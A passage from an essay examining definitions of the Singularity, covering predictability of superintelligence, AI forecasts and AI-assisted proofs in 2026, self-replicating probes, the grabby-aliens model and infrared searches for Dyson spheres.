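His standard example is chess. If you could predict every move of a much stronger player, you could play equally well by making the moves that player would make in your position. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict all the moves. Even a spectator with a 50 per cent chance of guessing each of the expert's moves would have only about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row. But you can still predict who will win. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 800 points above should score 99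 per cent.

A variation shows that uncertainty about a strong player differs from uncertainty about dice. Suppose you estimate the probability of each move the expert might make, as accurately as your understanding of chess allows. A machine then replaces the expert and picks moves at random according to your probabilities. You are no worse at guessing the next move than before. But you gave some bad moves a nonzero probability, so the machine will blunder sooner or later, and you would be much less confident that it will win. You knew that the expert's moves would lead to a win, whatever they were.

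In chess, though, everyone knows the goal and the rules. If the expert had secretly agreed to lose, your prediction would fail, and the expert's skill would make the defeat more certain. The wave forecast avoids part of this difficulty because Bostrom doesn't need to know the superintelligence's exact goal, only that it is one of the many that more matter would serve. Not knowing the rules is a harder problem. A chess player can't invent a new piece, but a greater mind may discover possibilities that are missing from our picture of the world, as settlers did from the locusts' point of view.

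Yudkowsky's example separates two things that Vinge's word "unknowable" runs together, and Bostrom's 1998 comment adds another. For the opening scenario they are:

- The outline: whether there is an expansion, what shape it has and how fast it moves.
- The detail: which asteroid the first probe mines, how the probes brake, and what the machines look like.
- The meaning: what all this machinery is for, and what it is like to live in it, if anyone does.

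If Bostrom's assumptions hold, people today can foresee the outline but not most of the detail, for the same reason that you can't foresee the expert's moves. To predict the design of the superintelligence's best probe, for example, they would have to be able to come up with that design themselves.

We can understand a goal without knowing the details of how it would be achieved. If the builders want park benches, we understand the goal but may have no idea how they make them. If they want the greatest possible happiness, we understand the goal in the abstract, but Bostrom said we may be unable to work out what a universe built for it would contain or to imagine the experiences in it. He accepted that posthumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would prevent us from predicting much of what they do.

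A definition based on unpredictability therefore has to specify what people can't predict. If it refers to the details of the future, the Singularity has happened many times, since nobody in 1800 could have described a microchip. If it refers to what future events will mean, the expansion might qualify, but so might a superintelligence that never left its laboratory. If it refers to the broad outline, a well-founded forecast of the expanding sphere counts against calling the expansion a Singularity.

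### Forecasts and proofs in 2026

No AI system yet meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so the events of 2026 can't show what happens once one does. But they give some idea of how well people foresee and understand machines that outperform them at particular tasks.

In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI models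 would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

These errors concern dates and speeds, which belong to the outline. Most of them ran in the same direction, so forecasters can try to correct for them. Earlier forecasts erred in the opposite direction, by expecting the Singularity too soon. Bostrom noted that Good expected it before 2000, Vinge before 2023 and Kurzweil by 2045, so the expected date had receded by about a year every year. The two records are good evidence that people date such things badly, but weak evidence for Vinge's horizon, because all these forecasts were about a period in which humans were still building the machines. The company leaders also came fairly close, perhaps because they had better information, or perhaps because they always predict rapid progress and were right this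 time.

"An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", in the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026), reported that Levent Alpöge had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the proof, let alone understand it.

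Most mathematicians had predicted that the hypothesis was true without knowing how it would be proved, much as one can predict the result in the chess example without knowing the moves. The check also supports part of Hanson's argument. The checking program has no information about prime numbers and couldn't have found the proof, yet it can confirm every step, so a weak system can follow the reasoning of a much stronger one if the steps are small enough. After the check, people knew that the hypothesis was true, but they couldn't learn why from the certificate alone.

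The length of the first version also made the proof look harder than it was. Michael Rubinstein's "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) reported checks of a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the original. The same imaginary reader would finish that version in less than three days, though understanding it would take longer. Nothing here suggests that the proof is beyond human understanding, as Vinge's strong claim would require. The case fits his mild claim quite well, because people obtained an important result and then had to work to understand it.

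Researchers may fail to understand a result simply because they haven't taken the time. The programme committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. This too is evidence for the mild claim, since some people understand less of the research they publish. It is also evidence against the strong claim, because the committee would hardly require explanations if it thought that nobody could give them.

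The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a more direct test of Nielsen's approach. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, in which you are given a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no choices, and must decide whether any set of choices satisfies them all. Computer scientists had conjectured that for every method, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of choices. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in "The Exponential Time Refutation", describes an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked proof. He adds that many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support. He also reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, which suggests that people could understand an idea they had failed to find.

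Anyone who had listed the Exponential Time Hypothesis among the things no superintelligence could overcome would have been wrong, and an AI well short of superintelligence would have shown it. Vinge's warning to Benford about misconceptions applies exactly here because the hypothesis is a conjecture. People believe conjectures because nobody has found a way around them, which is poor evidence about what a better mind would find.

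Theorems are a safer basis for prediction. For ordinary computers, Nielsen's example rests on the theorem that some problems solvable in exponential time have no efficient solution. Succinct Circuit Value is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently, whoever programs it. The refutation doesn't affect this result. Nielsen's claim about quantum computers was too strong, however, because the theorem doesn't establish the same limit for them, though most experts expect it to hold.

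The light-speed limit is less certain than a theorem but better supported than a conjecture like the Exponential Time Hypothesis. No proof guarantees that relativity describes the world correctly, but a century of experiments supports it, whereas the main support for the hypothesis was that clever people had failed to refute it. If a superintelligence did find a way around the limit, forecasts of how fast the sphere could grow would be badly wrong. Whether a sphere forms at all depends much more on what the superintelligence wants than on the limit.

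## Whether superintelligence and expansion must come together

A superintelligence might not want to spread, and mindless machines might spread without one. Both possibilities are problems for defining the Singularity as superintelligence and cosmic expansion together. Suppose a superintelligence appears in 2040, takes over science and most of the economy, and never launches a probe. Under the combined definition, the Singularity would not happen until expansion beyond the Solar System began, but few people living through these changes would accept that it hadn't happened already.

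### Replicators without minds

To copy itself, a machine needs instructions, energy and raw material, but it doesn't need to understand anything. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA, which would fit in little more than a megabyte, and in good conditions it divides every twenty minutes. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter mentions bacteria as proof that surviving and replicating successfully isn't enough for intelligence. Bacteria have also altered a whole planet. Some produced free oxygen as waste, and Vinge recalls in the essay he attached to his 1998 replies that this oxygen drove another large group of bacteria from the Earth's open surface almost two billion years ago.

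A probe has a harder job than a bacterium, because it has to find metals in an unsurveyed asteroid and turn them into working computers and engines. Simple probes would often fail, but the expansion could survive many failures. Suppose every successful probe sends copies to twenty stars and eighteen of the copies fail. The other two each send out twenty more, so the number of newly settled stars doubles with each generation. If no two probes choose the same target, the seventeenth generation settles more than 100,000 stars. If nineteen out of twenty failed, the expansion would barely keep going, and with any more failures it would die out. Greater intelligence would lower the failure rate, but the expansion doesn't need it as long as more than one copy in twenty succeeds.

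Designing the first replicator may require a greater mind than ours. In his 2007 talk about a future without the Singularity, Vinge lists general assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from molecules, among the advances that people never achieve. He thought they would depend on something like AI for their greatest success. If he is right, mindless expansion is possible in principle, but only a superintelligence could start it. Ellery is more hopeful and considers self-replication a near-term technology.

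In 1998, Bostrom and Vinge discussed a related case, in which people have mature nanotechnology, including a nearly general assembler, but no superintelligence. Bostrom expected very fast progress by the standards of the day, but no singularity, because the design work would still take several years. Vinge also expected no singularity, but because he thought people's tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off, as in the golden age that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted.

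Bostrom described a delay in progress, while Vinge described a limit to it. Someone who thinks an upheaval spread over ten years is fast enough could accept everything Bostrom wrote and still call it a Singularity, but Vinge's reason rules that out. Both reasons concern design, however, and people would have to design a replicator only once, so a society whose progress had permanently levelled off could still send out machines that consumed the planets of a hundred thousand stars.

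Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would supply more than enough computing hardware, and he guessed that researchers could then produce superintelligence within a few years, or copy outstanding human brains into computers and run them faster. If so, simple probes might not get far before faster ones overtook them. Suppose people launched simple probes at a tenth of the speed of light and built a superintelligence twenty years later. If it immediately launched its own probes at half the speed of light, they would overtake the simple ones five years after that, before any had reached a star.

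In Vinge's view, humans could settle the stars themselves without superintelligence, but only if something limited progress in computing. He told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that hadn't yet had its singularity. His 2007 talk, in which humans do settle the stars, supposes that software never becomes good enough to produce a singularity. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* makes a similar assumption. According to his 2005 USENIX talk, it is set thousands of years after progress in hardware and software has levelled off.

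### Inward and outward explosions

Hutter describes two ways a society of software minds could grow. In an inward explosion, the minds rebuild a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, until it becomes computronium. In an outward explosion, they convert more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency. He calls the software minds insiders and the ordinary people watching them outsiders.

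During an inward explosion, outsiders could at first record what the insiders were doing and replay it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Later their equipment would be too slow to record the insiders at all, and they could measure only crude physical properties of the machinery. Hutter doubts that they would still connect these measurements with intelligence. He cites the result from information theory that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Insiders would have good reasons to compress everything, so their whole society might look like noise to outsiders.

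The insiders might notice even less. If their minds and virtual surroundings ran a thousand times faster, everything inside would seem normal, but the outside world would seem to slow down so much that one day outside would last nearly three years for them. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from inside or outside. This is a problem for any definition of the Singularity based on what people experience.

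Outsiders would easily notice an outward explosion. They would have to compete with the growing computer world for resources, and they would lose. They might flee for a while, but the frontier could eventually move too fast for anyone to escape. For insiders, the extra computers would mean more minds, but not faster or cleverer ones. A larger society might invent things more quickly, or even amount to a more intelligent super-organism, but Hutter isn't confident of this because he sees no clear sign that decisions become more intelligent as more individuals take part.

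A civilisation can become vastly more intelligent without using any more matter, or take over a galaxy without producing any mind greater than those it started with. Pure cases of either are unlikely, and Hutter thinks computing is now growing in both ways, since people are building faster computers and more of them.

Going inward may only postpone expansion. Once its computers were as good as physics permits, a superintelligence that still wanted more computing would have to collect more matter. Hutter argues that in a society of competing minds, those that try to acquire resources spread while the others disappear, so before long nearly all the remaining minds want resources. He allows that a single mind, or a society under one strict government, might behave quite differently. A superintelligence with no local rivals is therefore the most likely to stay where it is.

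### Smart's inner space

The futurist John Smart (2011), in *The Transcension Hypothesis*, goes much further than Hutter and argues that every sufficiently advanced civilisation turns inward. As Messerly (2016) summarises the idea in *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"*, civilisations move into "inner space", where their machinery becomes ever smaller, denser and more efficient, and they end up at "a black-hole-like destination". Smart sees this as a kind of growing up. In the journal version, *The transcension hypothesis*, he compares it to the development of genetically identical twins, who turn out alike in many respects even though chance affects the details.

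His strongest reason for expecting this is the speed of light. As the website Centauri Dreams explains, signal delays matter less at smaller scales. A signal takes about four hours to get from the Earth to Neptune, but about three trillionths of a second to cross a millimetre. A mind spread across the Solar System would spend most of its time waiting for messages from its other parts, while a tiny one could finish an enormous number of thoughts in that time.

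This is a good reason for a superintelligence to keep its thinking in one place, but a weaker reason to leave everything else alone. Distant matter could still supply fuel, store copies of the mind in case of an accident, or help defend it against rivals. A mind that wanted to become as dense as a black hole might also want to add more mass to itself.

The main objection to Smart's hypothesis is that it requires every civilisation to turn inward. If a million did so and one sent out self-replicating probes, those probes could still fill the galaxy. Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes Smart's reply that civilisations that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", which are very rare late in the life of any developing system. He expects astronomers to find at most brief broadcasts, or subtle engineering in small parts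 of a few galaxies.

But rarity is poor protection against something that copies itself. The human body has about 30 trillion cells, and nearly all of them develop as they should. Yet about 40 per cent of people get cancer, according to Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. One cell that escapes control can be enough to cause it. Calling failures "very rare" therefore doesn't explain why nobody has filled the galaxy. Smart needs something that stops those failures from growing.

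The objection is much less serious for a single superintelligence. Superintelligence need not lead to expansion if even one such mind could prefer to stay small, and nothing in the objection makes that unlikely. If Smart is right about even a few civilisations, they would have had a Singularity by Vinge's definition without converting another star.

### Too strange to talk to

The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked his colleagues over lunch where everybody was. The galaxy has billions of stars like the Sun, many of them much older, so other civilisations have had plenty of time to reach us, but we see no sign of them. This is the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg's study of travel between galaxies strengthens it, because if the methods they describe work, civilisations from millions of other galaxies could also have reached us by now.

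In his 1995 interview with Kelly, Vinge mentioned two explanations. Civilisations might destroy themselves, or they might become "so weird there's no way to interact with them". He had come to take the second more seriously because he could see humanity becoming weird. Bostrom rejected this explanation in 1998 because he expected any superintelligence to start a colonisation wave, however strange it was.

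Vinge and Bostrom were answering slightly different questions. Strangeness could explain why nobody talks to us, but Bostrom wanted to know why nobody has taken our planet, which we would notice even if we couldn't talk to whoever did it. Elsewhere in his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that people might fail to recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and take it for "just another force of nature". That could serve as an answer to Bostrom, since astronomers might already have seen alien engineering and explained it as physics. This is possible, but it would be very hard to test because almost any puzzling object in the sky would fit.

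Vinge didn't insist on his suggestion. In the same replies he wrote that self-destruction would explain Fermi's paradox better than the Singularity does. Later, in McCauley's *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), he said he had "no idea what the answer is". Self-destruction has the same weakness as Smart's hypothesis, because every civilisation would have to do it before expanding. And a superintelligence that destroyed its own civilisation would remain and could still expand.

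### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues explain why we might see no expanding civilisations even if many exist. They define these "grabby" civilisations by four properties: they all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, arise according to a particular law and only in regions that no other has taken, and last until another displaces them.

The law describes how long advanced life takes to appear. It assumes that evolution must pass several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of passing all of them within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many small stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that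 more than 99 per cent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

We therefore seem to be surprisingly early. In their model, the reason is that grabby civilisations will soon occupy the whole universe, so anyone who finds it empty has to appear before then. They estimate three quantities from what we observe:

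- The number of hard steps comes from the timing of major events in the Earth's history. They use 6 as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible for large regions of space.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from humanity's own date, which they treat as a typical starting date.
- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky.

Hanson and colleagues argue that the second estimate is informative even if humans never become grabby. They compare it to judging a planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump, even if you never do. The comparison is fair, but the estimate is still based on only one civilisation and will be wrong if ours is unusual.

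The third estimate relies on a selection effect. If grabby civilisations expanded slowly, some of their regions should look large in our sky. If they expand at more than about three quarters of the speed of light, a planet could see one coming for only a short period before it arrived. At any given time, most planets have either seen nothing yet or already lost their inhabitants, so anyone still able to look will probably see no grabby civilisations.

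With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues used the empty sky to estimate the speed of expansion, so it isn't evidence for the model. They also consider that the changes may be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case the expansion could be slower, and astronomers should look for long circular arcs in the sky, where one region meets another.

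The definition of "grabby" doesn't require superintelligence, so mindless replicators would qualify if they spread fast enough and changed what they reached. Another of the estimates is based on the assumption that grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, which last a million years on average. In that case, we can expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations becomes grabby. To expect one there now, the figure has to be below about one in 10 million. So if superintelligence nearly always leads to a visible expansion, either our galaxy has had hardly any civilisations or hardly any of them built a superintelligence.

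### Looking for the heat

Builders who collect a star's light have to get rid of the energy after using it, mostly as infrared radiation. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres would be dimmer than expected in visible light and brighter in the infrared. Dust has a similar effect, which makes such galaxies difficult to find.

The most careful search so far is *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, by Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026). They modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness measurements at 24 wavelengths. To test the method, they added simulated Dyson spheres to the data in 1,419 trials. In galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect Dyson spheres that together captured as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight. They found none in the real data, and conclude with 95 per cent confidence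 that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have Dyson spheres capturing a quarter of their starlight.

The limit isn't lower because the search covered only 129 galaxies. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that if N thorough searches find nothing, the true share is probably below about 3/N. A limit of 2.6 per cent corresponds to about 115 thorough searches, slightly fewer than the 129 galaxies because the method would miss some swarms. Astronomers would have to examine about three million galaxies equally well to lower the limit to one in a million.

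There have been larger but cruder searches. Curtis and colleagues describe a search of about three million galaxies that found none completely enclosed by very cold machinery, though it would have missed any that were only partly enclosed. They also criticise the WISE/CatWISE study, which covered about 20,000 galaxies, for leaving out those whose infrared colours suggest rapid star formation or an active black hole. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres might have similar colours. Radio surveys give a tighter limit, though a superintelligence might not use radio. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies emits artificial radio waves with power on the scale of a whole galaxy's.

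Searches of single stars have produced candidate Dyson spheres, but the case for the best-known ones has weakened. In 2024 Project Hephaistos picked out seven from about five million stars within roughly a thousand light-years, and *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) mentions three more found later. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined two of the original seven with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a distant, dusty galaxy almost directly behind each star. The telescope that supplied the original data had blurred each star and galaxy into one point. The other candidates are unresolved, but for most of the original seven the infrared light seems to come from slightly beside the star, which suggests the same explanation.

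### How much the silence tells us

The number of expansions we should expect to see is roughly the product of three factors: how many superintelligences have existed in the places astronomers searched, how likely each was to expand, and how likely we would be to notice. The searches limit this product, not each factor separately. If those places had contained a thousand superintelligences, and any expansion would have been visible, seeing no expansions would mean that no more than about three in a thousand expand. If they had contained none, we could learn nothing from the searches about what superintelligences do. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

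The third factor is uncertain too. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the null results support the idea that civilisations using a whole galaxy's energy are rare or absent, but they don't rule out machines that expand quietly. Small factories on a few asteroids around each star would produce far too little heat for an infrared search of galaxies to detect. The paper recommends looking for artefacts and other weak traces instead.

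The silence does count against believing both that superintelligence is common in the universe and that it nearly always expands in a way we could see. Someone who believes both has to give up one, or suppose that the waves of expansion move so fast that we are unlikely to see one before it arrives. Bostrom rejected the first belief because he thought that life or intelligence rarely evolves, and Smart rejected the second. Infrared telescopes can't show which of them is right, because they detect machinery whether or not a superintelligence built it. Their results put the same limits on mindless replicators as on superintelligent builders.

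### Five test cases

The table applies four definitions to five cases. The growth column requires a runaway in intelligence or technology, and the expansion column requires machinery that spreads through space and converts the matter it finds. The last column treats Bostrom's three claims separately. He uses "verticality" to mean extremely fast technological development.

| Case | Vinge | Growth | Expansion | Bostrom's three claims |
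|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening scenario | Yes, before the launch | Probably, before the launch | Yes, from the launch | Superintelligence: yes. Verticality: probably. Unpredictability: disputed |
| A superintelligence that stays home | Yes | Depends on what it does | No, unless converting one planet is enough | Superintelligence: yes. Verticality: depends on what it does. Unpredictability: disputed |
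| Mindless replicators | No | No, though their mass explodes | Yes, unless they have to spread intelligence | None |
| A slow human-led settlement of the galaxy | No, unless the settlers become greater minds | No | Disputed | None, with the same exception for superintelligence |
| An alien wave reaching Earth | Elsewhere, if greater minds started it | Elsewhere, if at all | Yes, but the date is disputed | Superintelligence and verticality: perhaps, elsewhere. Unpredictability: disputed |

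In the opening scenario, growth and verticality are probable but not certain, since the engineers might have built the superintelligence in a single step. A machine that can design interstellar probes would almost certainly speed up the rest of industry, and it would be strange if nobody used it to design better machines. The scenario is not unpredictable if predicting it only requires foreseeing the outline of the expansion, but it may be if people also have to foresee what the converted planets are for.

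A superintelligence that stays on Earth could go through one of Hutter's inward explosions, which would satisfy the growth definition and probably count as verticality. If it reached its full ability at once and then spent its time on pure mathematics, it would satisfy neither. Whether an inward explosion counts as expansion is contested, because it could consume the whole Earth. Hutter defines a singularity as infinite change in a finite time, which he thinks physics will probably prevent, but he treats a planet made of computronium as "a reasonable approximation". Such a planet could count as expansion for people who care about converting mass, but not for those who care about spreading through space. Unpredictability is harder to rule out here than in the opening scenario, because there is no expanding sphere with an outline to forecast, and the inside of the explosion may look like noise.

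Mindless replicators can double their mass every year on a planet, but the millionth machine is no better than the first, so neither intelligence nor technology is growing. They meet the expansion definition if it requires only converted planets. Kurzweil would not count them, because he expects intelligence to fill the universe. They are also more predictable than almost anything else on the list, because they do the same thing everywhere. However, copying errors might let them evolve, as microbes on Earth eventually evolved into people.

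The human settlers might stop being human before they had settled most of the galaxy. Vinge thought it reasonable that the species would become something greater within 20,000 to 50,000 years, even without the Singularity. At one per cent of the speed of light, settlers would travel only 500 light-years in 50,000 years, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so most of the settlement would happen after that change. The expansion entry is disputed because the settlers spread but leave most planets as they are, which meets half of the definition. Nobody could forecast their culture 50,000 years ahead, but it would gradually become harder to predict, whereas Bostrom's unpredictability requires a point at which prediction fails.

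The alien wave is the hardest case for Vinge's definition. He discussed "post-singularity" alien civilisations in the interview with Blaschke, so he was willing to apply the word to other species. If greater minds launched the wave, there was a Singularity on their planet, perhaps millions of years ago. The wave brings the results of that Singularity to Earth, but nobody here has created or become anything greater. If the wave consists of simple replicators that no greater mind ever designed, there was no Singularity anywhere. The same reasoning applies to the growth entry, because any runaway progress took place among the builders, and human progress would stop when the machines arrived.

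The expansion definition clearly covers the wave but leaves the date open. The Singularity began long before humans existed if it is dated from the launch, or when the first machine landed on Earth if it is dated from arrival. Whether the wave was unpredictable is disputed, because people on Earth couldn't have known the date before light from the launch reached them, but astronomers could calculate it afterwards. Bostrom's claim is about knowledge that nobody can have, so it doesn't cover people whom the light hasn't reached yet.
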